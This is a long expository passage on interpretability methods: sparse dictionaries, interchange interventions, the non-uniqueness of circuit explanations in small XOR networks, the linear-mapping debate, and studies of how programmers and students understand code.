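### Sparse dictionaries and automatic labels

Probes and circuit searches find only what a researcher has thought to look for. Sparse dictionaries are meant to find features without such a choice. Many researchers suspect that networks spread each feature over many neurons, as a direction in the space of activations, and so fit in more features than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull these features apart. It turns the activations h into a much longer list z and then rebuilds h from it:

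z = max(0, Eh + c) and ĥ = Dz + d.

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the lists c and d to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is small when the rebuilt activations ĥ are close to the originals. The second penalises large entries in z, so most entries are zero for any given text, and a larger λ makes more of them zero. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using this method on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

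At this point the entries are numbered but not labeled. To label an entry, researchers collect the texts on which its value is highest and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They can then test the description by giving it to a model with new texts and asking the model to predict where the entry will be active.

Suppose one entry is most active on "a high of 77 °F", "a fever of 101 °F" and "water freezes at 32 °F". Three descriptions fit these texts but lead to different predictions about others.

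| Description | "bake at 350 °F" | "a high of 25 °C" |
|---|---|---|
| temperatures in Fahrenheit | active | inactive |
| numbers before a degree sign | active | active |
| weather, health or water in Fahrenheit | inactive | inactive |

If the entry is active on the first new text and inactive on the second, only the first description fits the result. The language model supplies the meaning when it reads the texts and writes its description, drawing on what it has learned about human language, much as a network that renames decompiled variables draws on other people's programs. The test can show that a description is wrong, but it cannot show whether the entry stands for the warmth of the air or for something people write, because "temperatures in Fahrenheit" and "mentions of temperatures in Fahrenheit" predict the same activity on every text.

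The experimenter's settings also affect the labels. A larger dictionary may replace a single entry for temperatures with separate entries for Fahrenheit and Celsius. Researchers call this feature splitting. Williams and colleagues report that they lack a principled way to choose between the finer and coarser divisions. They doubt that there must be a single correct division, since biologists study both organs and cells without asking which level is real. On this view, the choice depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling the model's outputs or detecting deception.

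### Interchange interventions

A researcher can also start with a complete hypothesis about how a network works. She writes a simple algorithm with named variables and decides which part of the network corresponds to each variable. She then picks two inputs, a base and a source, runs the network on the source, and copies the activations of one of those parts into a run on the base. She makes the same swap with the corresponding variable in the algorithm. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the algorithm and the network should give the same output. This procedure tests for causal abstraction, the relation described earlier in which a simple model keeps matching a detailed system under intervention.

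Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of exchanges for which the outputs match. For one variable and n inputs, there are n² ordered pairs of base and source, so

accuracy = (number of pairs with matching outputs) / n².

A small network turns on the heating when someone is at home and it is cold. A researcher hypothesizes that it implements an algorithm with two variables, Home and Cold, that outputs 1 if both are 1. The network has two hidden units: unit 1 is on if someone is at home and it is cold, and unit 2 is on if it is cold. The heating comes on if both units are on. The network and the algorithm agree on all four inputs. The researcher matches Home with unit 1 and Cold with unit 2.

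Suppose it is cold and nobody is home in the base, and it is warm and someone is home in the source. Copying Home from source to base gives the algorithm a cold house with someone in it, so it turns the heating on. But unit 1 is off in the source because it is warm there, so after the exchange the network leaves the heating off. With the same source, the outputs also differ when someone is home in the cold base. The outputs match for the other 14 pairs, so the accuracy for Home is 14/16.

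For Cold, the outputs differ when the base is a warm, occupied house and the source is a cold house, occupied or not. This again gives two failures in 16, so the accuracy over both variables is 28/32, or 87.5%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a network gives the right answer for all four inputs but fails six exchanges, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

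The score of 87.5% should be compared with 75% rather than zero. If the researcher had matched Home with a part of the network that has no effect on the output, the exchanges would not change the network's output, and 12 of the 16 pairs would still match. A better hypothesis replaces Home with a variable that is 1 when someone is at home and it is cold. This variable matches what unit 1 does, and the accuracy rises to 100%.

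If a variable has no separate group of neurons, researchers can first apply a translation of the kind described earlier and then make the exchange. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines such exchanges, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a rotation as the translation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies such methods to the language model Alpaca. It counts an algorithm as a faithful interpretation only relative to a chosen alignment between the algorithm's variables and the network.

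The meaning comes from the algorithm and is set before the first exchange. If Home meant "the customer has paid", Cold meant "the item is in stock" and the output meant "ship the order", all 32 comparisons would give the same results. The researcher has good evidence about how the network combines two conditions, but she learned what the conditions are from whoever connected its inputs.

### Imported labels and causal history

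Renaming every label leaves the measured numbers unchanged in all four methods. This suggests that people supply the labels' meanings and that the network contains only numbers. On this view, "Fahrenheit entry" is a convenient nickname.

A network also has a history, which its numbers don't record and the argument from identical copies left out. Suppose that training strengthened a pattern of activations in a language model because the pattern helped predict how sentences such as "it was 90 °F, so she took off her coat" would end. The pattern helped because it tracked the temperatures in such sentences, many of which people wrote about real weather. Ruth Millikan's theory holds that a state stands for whatever it had to match for its users to succeed. On a theory like hers, the pattern could stand for temperature whether or not anyone has labelled it. The label would then be a claim about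 the network that could be true or false.

Whether a label is true would depend on more than which texts activate the pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. One is that the activations must have enough mutual information with the property, meaning that knowing them reduces uncertainty about it. A good probe can provide evidence of this. But activations can carry information that the rest of the network ignores, so training must also have favoured the pattern because of what it tracked.

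Jin and Rinard's second test comes closest to meeting this demand. They had generated every training text themselves, so they knew which hidden states of the grid lay behind each one and could test whether those states had left a trace in the network. They acknowledge that this is difficult outside artificial settings, because the comparison requires knowing what the texts would have been like under different rules. For example, nobody knows what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

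Even a complete history might not settle the label. During training, the pattern for Fahrenheit tracked both temperatures and mentions of temperatures, just as the heating controller's register tracked both the room's warmth and its sensor's resistance. Williams and colleagues argue that a theory of content is also needed, to explain what makes a pattern represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. The first view is therefore right about where researchers get their labels, but that doesn't mean no label can be true of a network. Showing that a label is true takes evidence about training and use, along with a theory of how that evidence bears on content, and none of the four procedures supplies that theory.

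### Explanations and beliefs in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the stronger view that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They reason that data inherit regularities from the world, and that a network can handle new cases only by learning some of these regularities. "Ur-explanation" is their term for the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They grant that this account may be uninteresting in places, since a network can also memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

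An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the outputs is not enough. For an input of 20, the routine computes 180, then 36, then 68. Explaining it as x + ⌊4x/5⌋ + 32 also gives 68, but with intermediate values of 16 and 36, and the 16 should be 180.

This standard gives researchers a definite aim, though Williams and colleagues would question Ayonrinde and Jaburi's belief that a network has just one ur-explanation. The standard also concerns the algorithm more than the labels, so the value 180 matches whether it is labelled as fifths of a degree or fifths of a currency unit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a representation corresponds to features of the input data "and hence the external world", but a theory of content has to justify that step from data to world. They also conjecture that people can understand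 the algorithms that generalising networks learn, and think that mechanistic interpretability could not succeed if they couldn't.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes going beyond labels for single features and interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Knowing that a feature labelled "Fahrenheit" is active isn't enough to tell whether the system believes that the room is at 68 °F, doubts it, or wants it to be true. Chalmers challenges researchers to build a thought logger, which would take the algorithmic facts about a system as input and list its attitudes over time. More ambitious versions would also record the system's reasons for an attitude or the mechanisms responsible for it. He notes that for people we have only piecemeal versions of this, based largely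 on their behaviour. He is open to including attitudes broader than the human ones.

Chalmers adds that the logger might also need facts about the system's environment. Without them, it would produce the same list for identical systems in the weather station and the warehouse, even if one believed it was 68 degrees outside and the other believed a customer owed 68.

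## Whether the methods single out one explanation

Two researchers who study the same behaviour in a network and agree on what the inputs are about could find different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. Yet interpretability researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as though there were only one. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards of validity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed this term from statistics and tested whether the field's usual standards make explanations identifiable.

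### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues used a very small network so that they could check every candidate explanation. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then looked for explanations made of logic gates, using two strategies that researchers also apply to large networks.

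The circuit-first strategy starts by listing the possible subnetworks, running each one with everything else removed, and keeping those that give the right answer every time. This yielded 85 perfect circuits. The next step is to find the logic gates that could describe each neuron in a circuit. A gate qualifies if its values fit the neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

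In the algorithm-first strategy, they started with a formula for XOR and tried to map its intermediate values to groups of neurons. They tested each mapping with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run into another. A mapping is perfect if every intervention changes the network's output as the formula predicts. They tried only two formulas, and both had perfect mappings, 159 in total, not counting those nested inside others.

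The 45,500 interpretations don't include simple renamings of 0 and 1, because Méloux and colleagues always read the higher activations as 1. So this ambiguity is in addition to the one that lets the same gate count as either AND or OR.

### Two explanations of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network of the same size. Two of them differ on a pair of neurons in the first hidden layer, U₁ and U₂. One assigns NAND to U₁ and NOR to U₂, and the other swaps them. NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only when both inputs are 0.

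This is possible because each neuron has three levels of activation. U₁ is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, below −0.003 when both are 1, and in between when they differ. U₂ behaves the same way, with boundaries at 0.693 and 0.230. A researcher reading a neuron as a binary gate has to group the middle level with the high or the low one.

| Inputs | Level of U₁ and U₂ | U₁ as NAND, U₂ as NOR | U₁ as NOR, U₂ as NAND | XOR |
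|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | high | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | middle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | low | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both interpretations describe the rest of the computation the same way. A neuron in the next layer computes "if NAND is 1, then NOR is 1", which is true when the inputs are equal, and the output neuron inverts the result. The resistor circuit discussed earlier had the same ambiguity, since its 2.5 volts could count as high or low until someone examined the switch it drove.

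An exchange could serve as the switch here. Suppose the base input is 0, 1 and the source input is 0, 0, and a researcher copies U₁ from the source to the base. If U₁ is NAND, its value is 1 in both runs, so the output should stay at 1. If U₁ is NOR, its value changes from 0 to 1, so the output should change to 0. At most one of these predictions can be right. Both interpretations passed the circuit-first test because that test compares values only in ordinary runs.

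The algorithm-first results for the same network favour NAND in U₂. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them had perfect mappings, twelve in total. All twelve put AND or its negation in U₂. But two of the four formulas turn into the other two if one swaps the labels 0 and 1 on the intermediate values, so it is fairer to count two formulas with six mappings. The shorter one is

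(A NAND B) AND (A OR B),

with OR in either U₁ or the layer's third neuron, U₃. The longer one computes OR twice, once in each of these neurons.

The large totals therefore overstate how much the explanations differ. Some of the 24 interpretations differ only in the gate they assign to a neuron that has no effect on the output gate. Others differ only in a gate's output for a combination of inputs that never occurs. Still, the stricter test leaves six mappings even when we ignore labels.

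### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The circuit-first counts are too low because the researchers left out circuits that used most of the network to keep the search from taking too long.

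To test whether a network has fewer explanations when it has to do more with the same neurons, the researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly between one gate and four, but not beyond that. Longer training helped less. Networks with very low error still had several explanations, as did untrained networks that happened to compute a gate. Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

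They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. Its layers had 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. It had too many circuits to list, so they searched only the last four layers and found 3,209 valid ones. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This shows that real images don't remove the ambiguity, but it is little evidence about whether greater size would, because the part they searched had only ten neurons.

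Later work has looked at language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) concludes that the problem seems to persist in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. This suggests that the number of explanations depends on the input as well as the network.

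### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The algorithm-first search on the XOR networks matched each variable with whole neurons. In larger networks, researchers usually redescribe the activations first. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the triviality theorem mentioned earlier, which allows any redescription, however complicated. It makes five assumptions:

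1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, with at least one left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Any algorithm that solves the task then maps perfectly to the network. The exchanges can use only values that actual inputs produce, as they do when researchers run the test in practice.

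In the heating network from the discussion of interchange interventions, for example, unit 2 is on when it is cold, and unit 1 is on when it is cold and someone is at home. Reading unit 1 as "someone is at home" failed for some exchanges. Both units are off in warm weather whether or not anyone is at home. This violates the second assumption, so no redescription could have repaired the reading.

Now suppose unit 1 has the value 0.1 when someone is at home in warm weather. The output responds only to values near 1, so the 0.1 never affects the heating. But it gives each situation its own pair of activations, so a researcher can translate these pairs as she likes.

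| Situation | Units 1 and 2 | Home, Cold | Differ, Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm, nobody at home | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| warm, someone at home | 0.1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| cold, nobody at home | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| cold, someone at home | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The third column belongs to an algorithm that turns on the heating when Home and Cold are both 1. The last column belongs to an algorithm that uses a variable called Differ, which is 1 when exactly one of Home and Cold is 1. This algorithm turns on the heating when Cold is 1 and Differ is 0.

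Suppose the researcher copies Home from "warm, someone at home" into "cold, nobody at home". She translates both states into values of Home and Cold, sets Home to 1 in the second, and gets 1, 1. Translating back gives the activations 1, 1, so the heating comes on, which matches the algorithm's output. All four combinations of Home and Cold have a matching state, so every exchange succeeds. The same is true of Differ and Cold, so both algorithms score 100%.

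The source contributed only a value of 0.1, which has no effect on the network's output. The translation turned that value into the 1 that switched on the heating. A perfect score therefore shows only that the network's states distinguish the inputs and that some state leads to each answer. The proof for deeper networks builds such translations layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry information forward.

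Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn these mappings by training. On the task in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, they found mappings with over 80% accuracy for untrained networks. They then used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has a variable that records the order in which the two names appear. With a complex mapping, untrained language models of every size they tried matched the algorithm almost perfectly, although the models couldn't do the task.

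The theorem itself doesn't cover untrained models, since it assumes that the network solves the task. It also guarantees only that a mapping exists, not that anyone can find it. For one algorithm in the pairs task, which copies the first object into a variable, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping. Further experiments suggested that the researchers' mapping was too small to capture the match.

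### Allowing only simple mappings

One reply is to forbid complicated translations. Many researchers use linear ones, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. This rules out the translation that rescued Home, which multiplies unit 1 by ten in warm weather and leaves it unchanged in cold weather. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only for the trained language model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on its own, so a linear translation may also contribute to the answers.

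Restricting the mappings to linear ones is reasonable only if networks store information linearly. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case where researchers had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. However, they cite small recurrent networks that remember sequences in a plainly non-linear way. A researcher using only linear mappings would miss such a variable, but allowing all mappings makes it possible to find a variable that isn't there.

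Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also find variables that the network doesn't use. They imagine a language model that writes English and correctly chooses between "is" and "are", then add a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

Suppose this neuron is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". Another direction in the activations controls the verb. It has the value −0.5 for a singular subject, and the model writes "are" whenever the value is above 0. Both sentences have singular subjects, so their states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). The researcher picks the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes, and copies only the component along it from the woman's sentence into the man's. The two states differ by (2, 0), and the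 part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). The man's state becomes

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5),

and the model now writes "The man next to the counter are". It looks as though gender controls the verb, but the model still writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman" when nobody interferes.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature because it combines a direction that only separates the inputs with one that controls the output. Real models don't contain neurons added for this purpose, but they can contain directions that separate inputs in ways irrelevant to the task. The researchers found parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the exchange test is necessary but not sufficient to show that a feature is real.

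### Accounting for every part, or preferring the simplest account

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. This requirement would expose the added gender neuron, since a complete explanation would have to state that the neuron has no effect. In the XOR network, the requirement would rule out the short formula with OR in U₁ if the explanation left out U₃, because exchanging U₃ also changes the output.

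Whether a component appears to matter can depend on how researchers test it. In one study in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting activations to zero and replacing them with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. An explanation that covers everything is also easy to produce, but it may be as hard to understand as the network itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, on its definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself.

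Preferring the simplest explanation would prevent that, but in the XOR network it conflicts with the requirement of coverage, because the short formula uses only two of the three neurons in the first hidden layer and the long one uses all three. Simplicity also doesn't determine whether the short formula's OR is in U₁ or U₃, since the formula is the same length either way. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why one extra node should be enough to reject a completely different explanation.

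Simplicity also depends on the language of the explanation. Compare the short formula with the version that has its intermediate labels swapped:

(A NAND B) AND (A OR B)

(A AND B) NOR (A NOR B)

Each has three gates, but if we allow only AND, OR and NOT, the upper formula needs four operations and the lower one five. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures simplicity by minimum description length, the bits needed to state a model plus the bits needed to state the data given that model. It looks for the simplest explanation that stays faithful to the network within a chosen tolerance. But it acknowledges that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing power, so two interpreters could correctly choose different explanations.

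### Testing explanations on new inputs

A mapping that has only memorised its training cases should fail on others. Sutter and colleagues found low accuracy when they tested their complex mappings on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing on new inputs is the most promising remedy, because mappings that had passed the ordinary test failed this one. But the same mappings had succeeded on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are. The test also can't be applied to the XOR network, because the data already include all four possible inputs.

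Circuits have a similar problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) says that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and seeks guarantees that a circuit will remain stable. Such a guarantee would be useful, but it wouldn't make the circuit unique, because a method could reliably return the same circuit out of thousands that work equally well.

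The explanation also depends on the choice of unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of large components, such as whole layers, recurred reliably but were much the same for every task, while circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks but also varied between examples of the same task. Neither kind gave a good description of how the model does a particular task.

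### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps a unique explanation isn't necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions. One could likewise accept any explanation that lets people predict and control a network. Defenders of linear mappings have made this argument in response to the criticism that their methods activate normally dormant pathways.

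This reply works for only some of the examples above. In the XOR network, a researcher can control the output through U₁ or through U₃, so both locations for OR are useful and she doesn't need to choose between them. But she can't accept both NAND in U₁ and NAND in U₂, because they predict different results for the same exchange. The parasite feature lets her control the verb but not predict it. Copying the diagonal component changes the verb, but anyone who concluded that gender determines the verb would wrongly expect "the woman next to the counter are".

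Researchers therefore have to check whether rival explanations of a real model make the same predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analytic choices and obtained different circuits. It then tested whether the circuits were functionally interchangeable, which might have made the differences harmless, and found that they were not. The paper focuses on explanations that companies file with regulators. If a filed circuit depends on choices that another competent analyst would have made differently, the regulator can't treat it as a settled fact about the model.

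### Rival algorithms and rival meanings

All these explanations concern how a network computes something, so they are about behavioural facts. An XOR network could control a lamp that has two switches, or it could signal an error when two copies of a digit disagree. Every explanation of how it computes XOR fits both uses. If a better standard ruled out all but one, we would know which neuron computes NAND but not whether the output means "light on" or "error".

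The two gaps also have different causes. The complete mechanics of the XOR network determine the result of every exchange, and therefore whether any given mapping passes. They don't provide a standard for choosing among the mappings that pass, but researchers can adopt a stricter one. By the argument from identical copies, no such standard could be a basis for choosing between the lamp and the error signal.

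Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove something close to uniqueness, but they assume that researchers have already divided a network's learned variables into blocks and matched each block with one concept. Under that assumption, the redescriptions that preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks are the ones that rewrite variables within a block and then perhaps reorder the variables while keeping track of which block each belongs to. Any other redescription breaks at least one abstraction, though it may preserve others.

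Their counterexample is the same step that replaced Home with Differ. Holding Home at 0 sets one variable to a constant. In terms of Differ and Cold, this intervention becomes "set Differ to whatever Cold is", which isn't a constant, and working out Home now takes both variables. So the two descriptions are not interchangeable. But the theorem doesn't favour Home, because the argument also works in reverse. If we start with Differ and Cold as the blocks, holding Differ at 0 becomes "set Home to whatever Cold is".

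In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between separately trained networks and approximately preserved their effects. The transfer is useful if researchers already know which block belongs to which concept. The theorem assumes this correspondence, so researchers still have to show that a block carries information about whether anyone is at home.

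## How understanding of a program has been tested

An explanation of a program can be correct, and even the only correct one, without helping anybody understand the program. To find out whether someone understands it, researchers have to give that person a task, such as answering a question, finding a fault or predicting an output. (The microprocessor study set no such task, and its authors simply compared their results with an engineer's account of the chip.)

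A test's answer key shows which kind of fact the test examines, because a question examines meaning facts only if its answer can change while the code stays the same. Suppose someone moves the routine from a weather station to a warehouse's billing terminal. The answer to "What does it return for 20?" is 68 in both places, so this question examines a behavioural fact. The answer to "It returns 69 for 21. Does that need fixing?" can differ between the two places.

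### Models of the program and of its domain

Psychologists were testing how professional programmers understand code by the 1980s. *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) reports a test of how 80 professionals understood and remembered short programs. In a second study, 40 professionals studied and modified longer ones. Pennington's work led to a distinction between a reader's program model, which covers the program's individual operations and the order in which they run, and the reader's domain model, which covers the program's goals and the problem it solves in the world.

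One of her examples is a 15-line program in COBOL, a language for business software, that reads a file of clients and their orders for a month. Suppose five clients order 10, 0, 20, 0 and 30 units. The program adds up 60 units and counts five clients, two of them inactive. It computes an average of 12 units over all clients and an average of 20 over those who ordered something, but prints only the second average.

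Pennington describes this program by its goals, by the path of the data, by the order of the statements, and by what happens under each set of conditions. Each description makes some relations easy to see and hides others. The order of the statements makes it clear that the program reads a record before adding its quantity to the total, but it is much harder to see from this order that counting the inactive clients is a step towards the printed average.

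The programmers first understood programs as procedures. In the second study, goals became more prominent later, especially for people who talked aloud while they worked. Pennington's final report on the project, *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), adds that the best readers explicitly linked steps in the program to the real-world objects they concerned. The poorest readers tended to think about the code or about the world, but not both.

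Questions about the order of statements test knowledge of behavioural facts, since the answers would be the same if the clients were patients and the orders were doses of a drug. The domain matters in unusual cases. For example, the program divides by zero in a month when nobody orders anything. A reader with only a program model can discover this, but she has to know the business to judge whether such a month could occur and what the program should print if it did.

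Knowledge of the domain also changes how people read programs. *The Relevance of Application Domain Knowledge* reports a study of 24 professional programmers reading programs from familiar and unfamiliar domains. They worked more from the top down in familiar domains, starting with an expectation of what the program does and looking for code that fits. In unfamiliar domains they worked more from the bottom up, piecing the program together from its statements, which may still be enough to predict every output correctly.

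### Explanations that combine workings and purpose

If the best readers connect the code with the world, an explanation that makes this connection for readers might help. Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, tested this idea with the board game Quarto!, which they treat as a technical artefact. Two players take turns placing 16 pieces on a four-by-four board. Each piece is tall or short, light or dark, square or round, and solid or hollow. A player wins by completing a line of four pieces that share a property, but the opponent chooses which piece the player places.

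Trained explainers taught the game to students who had never played it. In some sessions they focused on the pieces and rules, in others on strategy and goals, and in the rest they explicitly linked the two. The 104 students in the analysis then answered 25 agree-or-disagree questions about the game and six multiple-choice questions about board positions.

The groups did not differ significantly on the agree-or-disagree questions. On the board positions, students who had heard the linked explanation did better than the other two groups combined (p = 0.030, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). This result is fragile. Comparing the three groups separately gave p = 0.087, and including two students whom Terfloth and colleagues had excluded for failing an attention check raises the p-value for the combined comparison to 0.111. The measure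 was also unreliable because it had only six questions.

Explanations about rules lasted 4.4 minutes on average, the linked ones 7.6 and those about strategy 8.6. Extra time is unlikely to account for all of the linked group's advantage, because the strategy group had the longest explanations and did no better than the rules group.

The board positions do test whether a student knows one kind of fact about meaning, namely what the players are trying to achieve. If completing a line in Quarto! lost the game, the pieces and permitted moves would be the same, but many of the best moves would become blunders. However, the explainers in every group had instructions to teach the game so that the other person could win. The pieces also don't stand for anything, so the experiment cannot show whether linked explanations help people learn that a program's numbers are temperatures.

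### Finding planted errors

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how well people understand code by planting errors in it. They used three small programming tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order. Each of the 35 participants wrote one program unaided, produced another with help from the language model Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of the third task.

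The experimenter then changed the working programs by hand, for example by adding one to a number, turning a plus into a minus or negating a condition. Each program that participants had produced themselves got four errors, and the unseen program got five. Participants did not know about the test in advance, so they had no reason to study their code more than usual.

| Code | Errors found | False markings | Adjusted time per error |
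|---|---|---|---|
| written unaided | 88.5% | 3 of 127 | 32.5 seconds |
| produced with a language model | 80% | 4 of 116 | 41.6 seconds |
| never seen before | 66.9% | 17 of 134 | 87.2 seconds |

The differences in time are statistically significant, but some of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% for generated code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have partly measured recall. Participants who kept most of the model's code and copied the task description into their prompts also took longer to find errors.

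Of the 33 participants who rated their own understanding, 18 noticed no difference and gave the same rating to the code they had written and the code they had generated. The ratings were still informative, because each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per error.

What counts as an error depends on what the code means, but the participants did not have to work that out. They could see the task description and an example while they searched, so they only had to compare the code's behaviour with a specification. Someone who did not know what an invoice is could still find a plus that should have been a minus.

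The test would change if the researchers withheld the description. If they altered the routine to add 33 instead of 32, a reader who knew it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit would catch the error, because water freezes at 32 °F. A reader who knew only that it calculates bills would have no reason to question a fixed charge of 33.

Questions about purpose test this kind of knowledge more directly. Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites. Students who used a coding agent scored substantially lower than those who used a chatbot when asked to recall their code and explain its purpose. But a purpose can lie entirely inside a program, as when one function sorts a list so that another can search it. Only questions about a purpose outside the program, such as billing customers, require knowledge that the code may not contain.

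### The explainability gap

A reader could find every planted error by marking every line. Aiersilan (2026), in *The Vibe-Check Protocol*, proposes a score that guards against this, as part of a set of tests for students who program with language models. It uses the sensitivity index from signal detection theory,

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate),

where Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A student who flags 90% of the faulty lines and 10% of the correct ones scores 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. A student who flags 90% of both scores 0.

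Aiersilan's measure of comprehension is less successful. He calls it the explainability gap and defines it as

E = 1 − H(explanation) / (H(code) + ε).

H is Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. H(code) is the entropy of the program's control-flow graph, which shows the paths through its blocks of instructions. H(explanation) is the entropy of the concepts in the student's explanation, which an examiner maps against a list of correct concepts. The small number ε prevents division by zero. A gap near 0 is supposed to mean that the student's mental model matches the code's complexity, and a gap near 1 that the student is using the code as a black box.

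The formula is flawed because it compares two amounts of information without checking that the explanation is true of the code. Suppose a climate-control program has four equally likely branches, which heat, cool, ventilate or do nothing. Its entropy is 2 bits. A student who gives all four actions equal weight also scores 2 bits, so her gap is about 0, even if she thinks the program heats hot rooms and cools cold ones. The list of correct concepts doesn't help, because she uses the right concepts in the wrong places.

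The formula also penalises concise explanations. "It keeps the room comfortable" contains one concept, so its entropy is 0 and its gap is 1, the score for total incomprehension. The result is worse for the routine, which has no branches. If its control-flow graph is a single block, H(code) is 0, and with ε set to 0.01, an explanation with 1 bit of entropy has a gap of −99.

One could instead measure how much information the explanation and the code share. This would catch an explanation unrelated to the program, but it would miss a student who consistently swaps "heat" and "cool", because the student's explanation still conveys exactly which branch runs when, under the wrong names. Aiersilan says the protocol, including its formulas and thresholds, still needs empirical validation.

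### Predicting a network's outputs

The usual test of whether people understand a neural network is to have them predict its outputs. Researchers give them an explanation and some new inputs, and count how often their predictions are correct. An explanation makes the network simulatable to the extent that it improves these predictions. Measuring the improvement requires a control group that does not see the explanation. If people can predict a film-review classifier's output 85% of the time from the review alone, and 88% of the time with an explanation, the explanation has added only three percentage points.

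In a stricter version, people see an input and the network's output, then have to predict the output for an altered version of the input. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used both versions in 2020 to compare five explanation methods. Few of the methods clearly helped, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

Good predictions don't require an explanation. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that used live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it attempted were not on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box that did not exist.

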